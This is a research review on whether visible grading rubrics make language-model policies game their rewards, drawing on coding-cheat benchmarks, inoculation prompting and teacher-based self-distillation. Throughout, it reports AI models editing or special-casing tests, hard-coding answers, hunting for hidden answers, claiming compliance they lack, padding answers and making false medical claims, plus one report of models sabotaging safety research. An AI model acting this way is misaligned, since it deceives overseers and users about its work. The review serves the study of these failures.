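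Held-back criteria can't show whether the judge is too lenient. To check for that, the researchers could repeat both runs with a weaker and a stronger judge and track what Yang and colleagues call the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. If a visible rubric mainly helps a policy exploit the rubric's omissions, the damage should appear with both judges. Rubric-free judges would compare the finished answers, and every policy would be tested both with and without the rubric in its prompt. Running each combination three times would take 12 training runs, three times as many as in Mahmoud and colleagues' main experiment.

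The comparison needs the hidden-rubric policy because a policy can miss the held-back criteria simply through lack of ability. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating on programming problems, warns that code which passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may just be wrong, so it has a model read the code and counts only confirmed cheating. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a similar benchmark, a model that read the code was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests added little.

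### Taking the tests away

The best evidence on visible grading comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which takes programming problems from existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written descriptions. One problem asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range. For the range 10 to 20 the right answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by cheating.

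Of these tasks, 103 come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 come from SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software projects. Each task has one version in which a test expects a wrong value and another in which two tests contradict each other. When GPT-5 could read and edit the tests, it cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with a wrong value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a wrong value.

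Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests on SWE-bench:

| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | frequent | high |
| Read only | less frequent, but still present | high |
| Hidden | near zero | lower |

Hiding the tests hurts honest work because tests also show what the software should do, which descriptions often don't fully specify. A rubric in the prompt can help a policy in the same way.

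A visible rubric is most like a read-only test, because the policy can read it but can't change it. Much of the cheating in the first row therefore has no counterpart in rubric training. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 percent of their cheating on the contradictory tasks by editing the tests, which read-only access prevents. Read-only access doesn't stop an agent from writing code that treats the tested cases specially. That behavior, which was more common in OpenAI's models, is the closest counterpart to a policy that writes for the listed criteria.

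The near-zero rate with hidden tests is partly due to the experiment's design. An agent that can't see the altered test can't know that it expects 3, so it will fail whether or not it is honest. Zhong and colleagues think most of the few solutions that still passed came from agents that wrote their code to handle unexpected cases. The result therefore shows that seeing the tests gives an agent the means to cheat, but it is weak evidence of how inclined the agent is to do so.

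Hiding the rubric is a weak barrier to gaming, because a model can still learn from the reward which habits score well on most prompts. It should prevent gaming that depends on one prompt's details, such as exploiting a criterion that rewards a wrong fact, but it shouldn't bring gaming close to zero.

Agents also cheated more when they could submit several times and learn which tests had failed. Cheating on the contradictory tasks rose from 33 to 38 percent, while average success on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models are more inclined to cheat once their honest attempts have failed. A policy in training also gets feedback, as a reward for every rollout, but it can't revise its answer after receiving the reward.

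### Having the means to cheat and using them

Models that can see the tests don't always exploit them, and how often they do depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues showed agents the tests every time but varied the instructions. The loosest version asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of tasks with the loosest prompt and 1 percent with the strictest, while o3's rate fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. Performance on the original problems didn't change significantly.

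Letting agents stop and ask for a human also reduced cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

A trainer could try something similar with a visible rubric by telling the policy that the list is incomplete and that it should write for the reader. But the models in these tests had finished training, and nothing rewarded them for ignoring the instructions. If a policy gets more reward by writing for the list, training will gradually weaken its response to the warning. The warning would work better if the judge could detect violations, which is difficult when the violation is a long, unfocused answer.

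Model families also differ in how readily they exploit a flawed grader. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 coding problems whose checking programs have 26 kinds of flaws. The problem descriptions contain hints that could in principle let a model work out the flaw, so the grader is partly visible. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed checker's reward and a secure checker's reward grew five times more slowly than the reward itself. Some of that gap came from honest but buggy code that the flawed checker accepted.

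EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. The table gives the share of the new exploits that each model found.

| Model | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

The two models were equally able to find the flaws, but only GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, often used them unprompted. Mahmoud, Zhou, Hou, Wang and their colleagues all trained Qwen models in their rubric experiments. If an experiment showed Qwen policies their rubrics and found little extra gaming, the result might not hold for other model families. Qwen policies still readily gamed hidden rubrics in the existing experiments. Padding and disclaimers already appear in ordinary answers, so the policies didn't have to look for a flaw, and training only had to make these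 habits more common.

Reinforcement learning itself seems to increase this kind of behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, the prompt states that a program will only loosely check a set of written tasks, and one task file is empty. The model can report the problem or invent an answer in the right format. In another, the prompt states that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

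Every frontier model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most of the settings, and the multiple-choice setting had one of the three highest average rates. Four open models exploited the scoring more often after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks than before it, a relative increase of 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The researchers suggest that it was larger in the coding settings because much of the training involved code. If so, training a model on visible rubrics might also make it better at exploiting them, and coding benchmarks wouldn't detect this.

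Those settings differ in many ways besides what the model knows about its grader, so they can't isolate the effect of disclosure. The multiple-choice setting comes closest, because a model that knows the right answer has little reason to choose a wrong one other than the points offered in the prompt.

All eight models in *ImpossibleBench* came out in 2025, and newer work has reused its problems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Its instructions forbid bypassing the tests and tell agents to stop and explain if they can't complete the task. All of its agents could run the visible tests, so the paper is better suited to studying how cheating spreads between agents than what hiding the tests would do.

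### When the hidden grader becomes the target

Hiding the grader can also give an agent a reason to look for it. SWE-bench normally scores agents with hidden tests, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes several reports of agents that found existing answers instead of working them out. The code editor company Cursor reported that one frontier model got most of its successful solutions this way, and that the model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project's history and the web. In other audits, cutting off the network didn't end the behavior, but prompts that named the forbidden sources reduced it.

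Researchers who study coding rewards now treat both problems as routine. The cheating behaviors listed in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) include writing code to fit the visible tests and reasoning about hidden tests when deciding what to submit. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that the agents had worked together for days to trick their evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

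This objection to secrecy applies mostly to agents that have tools and can take many steps. In the rubric experiments, the policy answers a health question or writes a short story and can't search for the rubric. It can only guess what the judge scores highly or learn it from the reward. An agent that writes research reports with web access could look for its rubric, and would be more likely to find it if it came from a public benchmark.

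Hiding the grading criteria can also cause false claims by leaving a model unsure what counts as success. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a language model play a text adventure in which it could declare its quest complete or impossible at any time. Completing the quest ended the game automatically, so any declaration that it was complete was false. On six quests that were possible to finish, played ten times each, the model made a false declaration in 18 of 59 valid games. After a sentence explaining how to win was added, it made none in 58, and it spent more of its turns checking and fewer declaring.

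The experiment tested one player model in one invented world, and Bronder doesn't claim that the effect would be the same size elsewhere. Part of the drop occurred because fewer games reached a declaration when the model knew the criterion. The result still shows that disclosure can make a model more honest. However, software tracked the true state of the game world, so knowing the criterion helped the model meet it but not fake it. In other settings, a policy that reads its rubric can often do either.

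### From tests to rubrics

The coding results probably predict the direction of the effect for rubrics but not its size. Like a visible test, a visible rubric lets a policy exploit flaws specific to one prompt, but a test and a judge respond to different things.

Unlike a test, which specifies exactly which output passes, a criterion describes what the judge should look for, and the judge may not follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a criterion for each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations while keeping the answer the same, so a careful judge should have reversed its verdict. Gemma and LLaMA, two families of open models, did so in only 16.8 and 32.2 percent of cases, respectively. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, so a few faulty reversals may remain, but they are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

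When a judge's scores depend this little on the criteria, a policy learns less about what earns points by reading them. A visible rubric would then do less harm than a visible test, but only because the policy could already earn points in other ways. A stricter judge would reduce that kind of gaming but would also make the rubric's exact wording more useful to a policy that can read it.

A judge, unlike a test, can also be swayed by what an answer says about itself. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trained a policy with a rubric-based reward model and tested it on IFEval, where requests contain instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. Of the policy's 541 answers, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment and 56 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, up from 10 and 1 before training. The policy's average accuracy fell from 77.0 to 73.8.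 When the judge could use a program to count the words, the resulting policies made such claims at most twice.

The requests in this test state their own requirements, which gave the policy specific claims to make, as a visible rubric would. A policy with a hidden rubric can claim that its answer is thorough, but one with a visible rubric could claim to meet each criterion. No experiment has compared the two.

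*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that its judge gave high scores to answers that simply asserted their own correctness. When the answers were regraded by a judge that had to ignore such assertions and quote the passage that met each content criterion, the average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. For one policy after 600 training steps, all eight answers to a prompt had received full rubric credit in 41.2 percent of cases. GRPO can't learn from the rubric score in these cases because every answer has the same score.

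Cheating on a test is also easier to recognize as cheating than gaming a rubric is. An agent that edits a test or writes code for one case has broken an explicit rule, and the strict prompts in *ImpossibleBench* worked by reminding it of that rule. A policy that reads "mentions swimmer's ear" in a rubric and adds a sentence about swimmer's ear has met the criterion as written, so whatever restraint models have learned about tampering with tests may never apply.

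*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to *ImpossibleBench* for rubrics. Each task provides a few documents and asks for a firm conclusion that they don't support, so an honest answer has to point this out. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. A strong model, Claude Opus 5, then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible, honest or not. The rubric counts as exploited if this answer scores at least as well as an honest one and a separate check finds that it makes claims the evidence doesn't support.

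One task requires the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents include no prevention trials and no such number, but one criterion in the generated rubric gave full marks for the answer 0.0 percent, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited between 8 and 26 percent of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. On 45 harder tasks, which Qin and colleagues chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it exploited 36 to 98 percent. On those same 45 tasks, it never exploited rubrics written to match the task's list of permitted and forbidden claims. This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem that people can know the scoring rule without harm if meeting it honestly is the easiest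 way to score. When three models were told to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence, the attacker still exploited 22 to 49 percent of their rubrics.

The exact rates depend heavily on which model judges whether the answers are honest. When Qin and colleagues changed only the judge, keeping the same 45 rubrics and attacker's answers, the number of exploited rubrics was 15, 34 or 30, depending on the judge. The attacker was also explicitly told to maximize its score. A policy gets no such instruction, although its training pushes it the same way.

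The ivermectin case illustrates what a visible rubric adds. A policy that had never seen the rubric might learn to sound decisive, because decisive answers score well on many prompts, but it would have to find 0.0 percent by trial and error. The attacker found it on the first attempt. The attacker's instructions always included the rubric, so these rates combine what it learned from reading the rubric with what any determined attacker could have guessed. Running the same attacker without the rubric would separate the two and, unlike the missing training experiment, wouldn't require training a model.

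## Does gaming learned with the rubric in view persist without it?

Gaming that a policy learns with a rubric in its prompt probably weakens when the rubric is removed, but is unlikely to disappear. Most of the evidence comes from coding experiments in which researchers added a sentence inviting bad behavior to the training prompts and removed it before testing. A rubric doesn't invite bad behavior, so those results apply only partly to rubrics.

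The policy might learn to write for criteria only when it can see them, in which case a user who supplies no rubric, such as someone asking about a sore ear, would get an answer free of gaming. Or it might learn a general habit of padding and box-ticking, which would show up in every answer.

### Four combinations of training and use

| Rubric in training | Rubric in use | If gaming depends on seeing a rubric | If the habit spreads |
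|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | general habits, such as padding | the same |
| Hidden | Shown | general habits, plus some writing for the list | the same |
| Shown | Shown | gaming aimed at the listed criteria | the same |
| Shown | Hidden | little gaming | gaming in most answers |

The predictions differ only in the last row, which is also the row that matters most for a public chatbot.

Some skills seem to depend on the rubric's presence. Zhou and colleagues' always-visible policy scored low, and reward fell when Hou and colleagues removed RuscaRL's scaffold. Neither result shows whether gaming declines along with the skill.

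Whether gaming persists also depends on whether the prompt includes the rubric when the algorithm updates the policy. RuscaRL and RISE-RL leave the criteria out of the update so that the policy keeps what it learned from them, and this would carry over gaming in the same way. If the update prompt includes the rubric, gaming is more likely to remain dependent on seeing it.

### Asking for bad behavior during training

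Inoculation prompting means requesting an unwanted behavior in the training prompts, then leaving the request out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested it by training models to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning. One experiment trained Qwen2-7B on Python solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the test shown in the prompt. During training, some models got an ordinary prompt, and others got an instruction to write code that works only on that test.

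On ordinary prompts, the inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems. Those trained with two of the four inoculation prompts did better than the untrained model, although they had seen only cheating solutions in training. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

A likely reason is that a model learns little from an example it already expects. In this kind of training, the push towards a word is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model would hard-code an answer with probability 0.02 under an ordinary prompt and 0.6 when told to. The push is then 0.98 under the ordinary prompt and 0.4 under the instruction, and in the second case the instruction explains the behavior. Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts which drew out more of the bad behavior before training usually gave better protection, with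 correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases.

Another of their experiments is closer to showing a model its rubric, because the training prompt only states what the flawed data reward. Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others always scored lower. In the test data the pattern was reversed. Adding the sentence "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to the training prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the flawed data. A sentence about food or shoe size helped much less. So a training prompt can protect a model without giving it permission to cheat, at least when it describes the flaw exactly. A rubric differs because it lists what earns points but not which of those points are undeserved.

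### Does it work in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy generates its own answers, so a prompt that encourages cheating produces more cheating for the algorithm to reward.

In *Countdown-Code*, the model has to combine given numbers into a target number, and it can edit both its solution file and the file that checks the solution. Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, about 1.2 percent of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96 percent of problems. When the experimenters told it to exploit the loophole during reinforcement learning and removed that instruction for testing, the cheating rate fell below 20 percent. But the share of problems it actually solved also fell early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked better. The model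 then almost never cheated and solved about 78 percent of problems.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, got less consistent results. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose prompts mention that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer, but not that a model can replace this function by defining its own version. The untrained model cheated this way in 0.09 percent of its answers, and after 200 steps of GRPO it did so in 79 percent. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem correctly and replaced the function anyway. The test prompts used other names for the function, so the cheating didn't depend on the name run_tests().

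They then tried several inoculation prompts, with three training runs for each. After they removed the prompt, models from some runs rarely cheated, while models from others had learned the cheat almost completely. The most protective prompt told the model to care only about passing the tests and described the loophole, but it also reduced coding ability the most.

Anthropic tried inoculation in the kind of training it uses for its products. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. A system prompt that described the cheating as acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehavior, but the models still cheated during training. Wong and colleagues point out that the study didn't examine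 whether the models kept cheating once the prompt was removed, or how much the prompt reduced performance.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the result with Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems adapted from *ImpossibleBench*. By the end of training, nearly all of the model's answers were cheats. The model became broadly misaligned without inoculation, but with inoculation it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also mention another replication that found no measurable benefit.

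| Experiment | Policy | Cheating after ordinary training | After inoculation, with the prompt removed | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Countdown-Code* | Qwen2.5, 7B | 96% | under 20% | fell, then partly recovered |
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 79% | from low to almost complete, depending on the run | fell most with the most protective prompt |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3, 70B | about 100% | broad misalignment measured instead | not the focus |

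Developers use inoculation despite the mixed results. Anthropic used it when training two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

These experiments removed the invitation to cheat but still gave the model information about the grader. In *Countdown-Code* the model could still read the checking file, and Wong and colleagues' test prompts still named a grading function. Removing a rubric would go further, because the policy could then game only through general habits, such as padding and disclaimers.

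### Writing under one prompt and learning under another

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) introduced recontextualization, a related method that changes only the prompt used for the update. The policy writes its answers under one prompt, and the algorithm then trains it as if it had written them under another that is more permissive of the unwanted behavior. Writing under the permissive prompt can make cheating more common in the answers. Recontextualization avoids this, but the policy still learns to associate any cheating with the permission.

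With a rubric, this would mean that the model writes its responses without seeing the criteria and is then updated with the criteria in the prompt. This combination is untested, but it could be useful because it might tie gaming to prompts that contain a rubric. RuscaRL's update does the opposite.

The prompt's wording may matter more for imitation and recontextualization than for ordinary reinforcement learning. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general permission to cheat works well when the policy generates its outputs and learns from them under the same prompt. Imitation and recontextualization seem to need a prompt that describes the particular misbehavior, which the trainer may not know in advance.

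### How a hidden habit comes back

If gaming does become attached to the rubric, a test on ordinary prompts would miss it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers, then asked it unrelated questions. With the exact training prompt restored, 11.6 percent of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's. Similar prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning triggered no misalignment in the model trained on its own answers.

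In another experiment, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler, and the inoculation prompt told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the inoculation prompt. Some also claimed to be Hitler when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters." Results varied widely between training runs.

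For rubrics, this suggests that a user's own list of requirements could trigger gaming. For example, someone might ask for the likely causes of ear pain, signs that they should see a doctor, and a short answer. That request looks a lot like a rubric, so a policy that games only when it sees criteria might game it too.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a study of models with 6.9 billion parameters, found that strong inoculation cut broad misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.3 percent or less. Some of the benefit remained even when the inoculation prompt was present in testing. Inoculation also worked better than placebo prompts, so the content of the prompt mattered.

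However, Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that in some experiments a fixed, irrelevant sentence in the training prompts was enough to make a model show what it had learned mainly when that sentence was present. This effect, which they call conditionalization, can suppress good traits as well as bad ones, and could explain why a policy trained with a rubric always in view does worse without one.

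In one experiment, Riché and Warncke trained models on prompts that state how the user will judge the answer, much as a visible rubric does. In one example, the user asks for a glossary of financial terms and says that more terms will make it better. The training answer gives twenty entries, including near-duplicates such as "asset" and "financial asset," or "liability" and "debt obligation." They then tested the models in chats with no stated criteria. Using different system prompts in training and testing was enough to substantially reduce broad misalignment, so part of what looks like inoculation may be due to the mismatch between prompts.

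Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of ways weakened conditionalization, often restoring the good trait but usually bringing back some of the bad one too. A rubric changes with every question, so a policy might tie its habits to rubrics less firmly than to one fixed sentence. But the heading above the criteria could stay the same across questions and might serve as a fixed cue.

### Does a rubric work like an invitation to cheat?

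Showing a model its rubric may not inoculate it against gaming, because a rubric asks for good behavior. In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project argues that the method works because the prompt asks for worse behavior than the training data contain, so training puts no pressure on the model to become more inclined to cheat. A rubric that asks for an explanation of ear pain doesn't ask for anything worse than the policy writes.

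The $1 - p$ argument suggests that a policy might stop box-ticking when the rubric is removed but keep using tricks that work on the judge. If the policy reads a criterion about swimmer's ear, all its rollouts may mention it, so GRPO has to learn from their other differences, such as whether a rollout assures the judge that it has covered every cause. The rubric didn't ask for that assurance, so training is more likely to make it a general habit.

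Some evidence suggests that cheating spreads to new tasks when nothing is done to contain it. *Countdown-Code* tested Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Counting only solutions that passed the visible tests, the model's rate of cheating rose from 3 percent before any training to 38 percent after reinforcement learning on the number game. The model also switched from replacing the checker to hard-coding the visible answers, so it hadn't just memorized one trick. But it could see some of the tests in both settings, so these results don't show that cheating spreads to prompts with no grader in view.

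Less gaming doesn't necessarily mean better answers, either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that had learned to agree with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Inoculation rarely led them to give the right answer instead.

### A result that would decide it

The two training runs proposed for comparing visible and hidden rubrics could also settle this question, if researchers tested each policy on three kinds of prompt. An answer could count as gamed when it beats the untrained model's answer on the rubric but loses to it in a rubric-free judgement. With invented numbers, the share of gamed answers might look like this:

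| Policy | Ordinary question | Question with the user's own list | Question with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the rubric hidden | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| Trained with it visible, gaming depends on the rubric | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| Trained with it visible, habit spreads | 55% | 55% | 60% |

The first column would show which prediction is right. A rate well below the hidden-rubric policy's would mean that the gaming depends on seeing the rubric, and a similar or higher rate would mean that it persists without the rubric. The middle column would show whether a user's list can trigger gaming.

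A low rate could also mean that the policy had learned nothing it could use without the rubric. The researchers would need to check that its ordinary answers were better than the untrained model's when judged without a rubric. They would also need a third policy, trained with a fixed block of irrelevant text in place of the rubric, to measure how much of the effect comes from changing the prompt at all. They could then repeat the visible-rubric run with RuscaRL's update. If gaming spread only in that run, the cause would be the update rather than the policy reading the rubric.

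## Can a teacher model see the rubric while the policy does not?

Yes, a copy of the model can read the rubric and correct the policy word by word, while the policy reads only the user's message, both in training and in use. Policies trained this way score about as well on rubrics as policies trained on a judge's rewards, and in some experiments their answers are much shorter. But they still make more false claims than the untrained model, and a teacher that writes for the rubric can teach the policy to do the same.

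The policy's prompt never contains a rubric, so the policy can't learn to depend on one the way policies always trained with a visible rubric seem to.

### Learning from a better-informed teacher

Privileged information is information that a teacher has during training but the learner won't have later. For example, a supervisor who knows what a surgeon later found might correct a trainee radiologist's reports on old scans, but in the clinic the trainee will have only the scan. Bablani and colleagues trace the idea to Vapnik and Vashist in 2009, and credit Lopez-Paz and colleagues with combining it with distillation in 2015.

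Distillation usually needs a larger model as the teacher. On-policy self-distillation uses the same model as both teacher and policy, so the teacher's only advantage is what it has read. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, describes the training loop for mathematics, where the teacher reads a worked solution. Replacing the solution with a rubric gives the teacher-only arrangement, in which the policy writes an answer from the user's message alone. At each position in that answer, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next word. The algorithm measures how far these probabilities are from the ones the policy gives without the rubric, averages the distances over the answer, and adjusts the policy to reduce the average.

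The quantity to shrink, the loss, is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, R, y_{<t}),\; p_{\text{policy}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, $R$ is the rubric, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before word $t$, and $T$ is the answer's length. $D$ measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

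$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{policy}}(v)}$$

Suppose the policy has just written "Your ear pain could come from," and only three words can follow. The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Policy | Teacher, having read the rubric | Push on the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| infection | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| earwax | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| swimmer's | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |

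The distance here is −0.22 + 0 + 0.55 = 0.33. Training pushes each word up or down in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the policy's, so the policy becomes more likely to mention swimmer's ear even if it wrote "infection" this time.

With a rubric reward, GRPO gives one number to the whole answer, so it can't penalize individual words. In the ear-pain example, it reinforced all of answer B, including the blind recommendation of the drops. A teacher given the criterion against recommending them would assign those words a low probability without penalizing the explanation of causes. It can also raise the probability of words that none of the policy's answers contain, which should ease the exploration bottleneck.

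The formula above is the forward KL, which mainly penalizes the policy for giving low probability to words that the teacher gives high probability. Swapping the two models gives the reverse KL, which mainly penalizes the policy for giving high probability to words that the teacher gives low probability. Bablani and colleagues tried both. Forward KL did slightly better on HealthBench in most of their Qwen runs, but it lowered accuracy on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, by 3 to 5 points, so they recommend reverse KL.

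### A rubric or a model answer?

Earlier work on self-distillation gave the teacher a correct solution. Bablani and colleagues argue that this suits mathematics better than open-ended questions, where a reference answer is only one of many good ones.

They tested the argument before any training. On answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself, a teacher with the rubric differed from the policy by 0.33 per word, and a teacher with a reference answer differed by 0.19. When they scored the reference answer instead of the policy's answer, the rubric teacher's difference barely changed (0.31), but the reference teacher's rose to 1.67. Reading one particular answer mostly helps a teacher predict how that answer continues, which is little help to a policy that has written something else.

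The results for the trained policies are consistent with this. The table shows each method's best result, on a scale where 1 is a perfect rubric score. The last row is from ResearchQA, a benchmark that measures how much of the relevant material an answer to a research question covers.

| Policy | Test | Untrained | Rubric reward | Teacher reads a reference answer | Teacher reads the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
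| Qwen2.5, 7B | HealthBench | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.215 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | HealthBench | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.347 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | HealthBench | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | ResearchQA | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.642 | 0.666 |

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, also found it more useful for the teacher to read the rubric than a good answer that the same model had written with the rubric in view. With the answer, the policy scored 2 to 3 points lower out of 100. They suggest that one answer may leave out some of the criteria.

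The result also depends on whose answers the teacher comments on. When Bablani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy on answers the teacher had written, its HealthBench score fell from 0.169 to 0.154 or below. Training on an even mix of teacher-written and policy-written answers raised the score to 0.178 from the same starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers the model had written with the rubric in its prompt left the score at 0.169.

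### Does it beat a rubric reward?

The true advantage is probably smaller than the table shows. Bablani and colleagues trained each configuration once, and on the 7-billion-parameter model the four versions of their method beat the rubric reward by only 0.010 to 0.022, with a standard error of up to 0.008 on each score. Their rubric-reward policies had also learned very little. They were trained on about 51,000 scored answers, and the best checkpoint came after a quarter of them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model on about a million answers scored by their strong judge, and its HealthBench score kept rising until step 350, when it reached 0.319.

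Rezaei and colleagues, who work with Mahmoud at Scale AI, ran the fairer comparison. They used the same large sets of medical and science prompts as Mahmoud's experiments, gave GRPO 16 answers per prompt, and used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the stronger GPT-5.4 for testing. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as percentages of the rubric score:

| Test | Untrained | Rubric reward | Teacher reads the rubric |
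|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medicine | 25.1 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| HealthBench | 23.5 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| RubricHub, science | 32.4 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| ResearchQA | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.2 |

Across four Qwen models, the average gain in medicine was 6.1 points with the teacher and 5.9 with the reward, and in science it was 4.9 and 4.5. Rezaei and colleagues reasonably treat these results as a tie, because most configurations had a single run and scores varied by about 0.4 points in one configuration that they repeated three times. With a stronger training judge, the reward tied with the teacher in medicine and beat it in science, 39.2 to 35.9.

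The teacher runs most clearly reduced computation by making no calls to the judge, while the GRPO runs needed about 1.0 million in medicine and 1.6 million in science. However, Robert and Qader cite a comparison on mathematics, where GRPO needs no judge model, in which each training step took 20.6 seconds with self-distillation and 11.2 seconds with GRPO.

All of these scores come from rubrics, so a policy could have raised them by gaming. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes some tests with fixed answers. One is GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which padding an answer does not raise the score. A Qwen3 policy with 8 billion parameters answered 64.5 percent correctly after training with a teacher that read rubrics, compared with 62.1 percent for a policy trained with rubric rewards and 60.6 percent for the untrained model.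 Over six benchmarks, the teacher-trained policy averaged 70.6 and the rubric-reward policy 69.6, so the advantage is again small.

### Shorter answers, but still more false claims

Padding was the main symptom of gaming in the hidden-rubric experiments, and a rubric-reading teacher seems to cause less of it. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 policies trained with rubric rewards ended up writing answers 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as those from policies trained with the teacher. The pattern didn't hold for Qwen3 models that reason before answering. In science, rubric rewards made their output shorter than before training, while the teacher made it longer.

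Rezaei and colleagues also counted false claims. They had GPT-5.4 list every checkable medical claim in the 7-billion-parameter policies' answers to 300 HealthBench prompts, then mark each as correct, incorrect or fabricated.

| Policy | Claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16 | 4.9 | 31% |
| Trained with a rubric-reading teacher | 26 | 9.1 | 35% |
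| Trained with a rubric reward | 38 | 17.3 | 45% |

On this measure, the teacher-trained policy is clearly better than the reward-trained one and clearly worse than no training. It added about ten claims per answer, about four of them false. The reward-trained policy added 23, more than half of them false.

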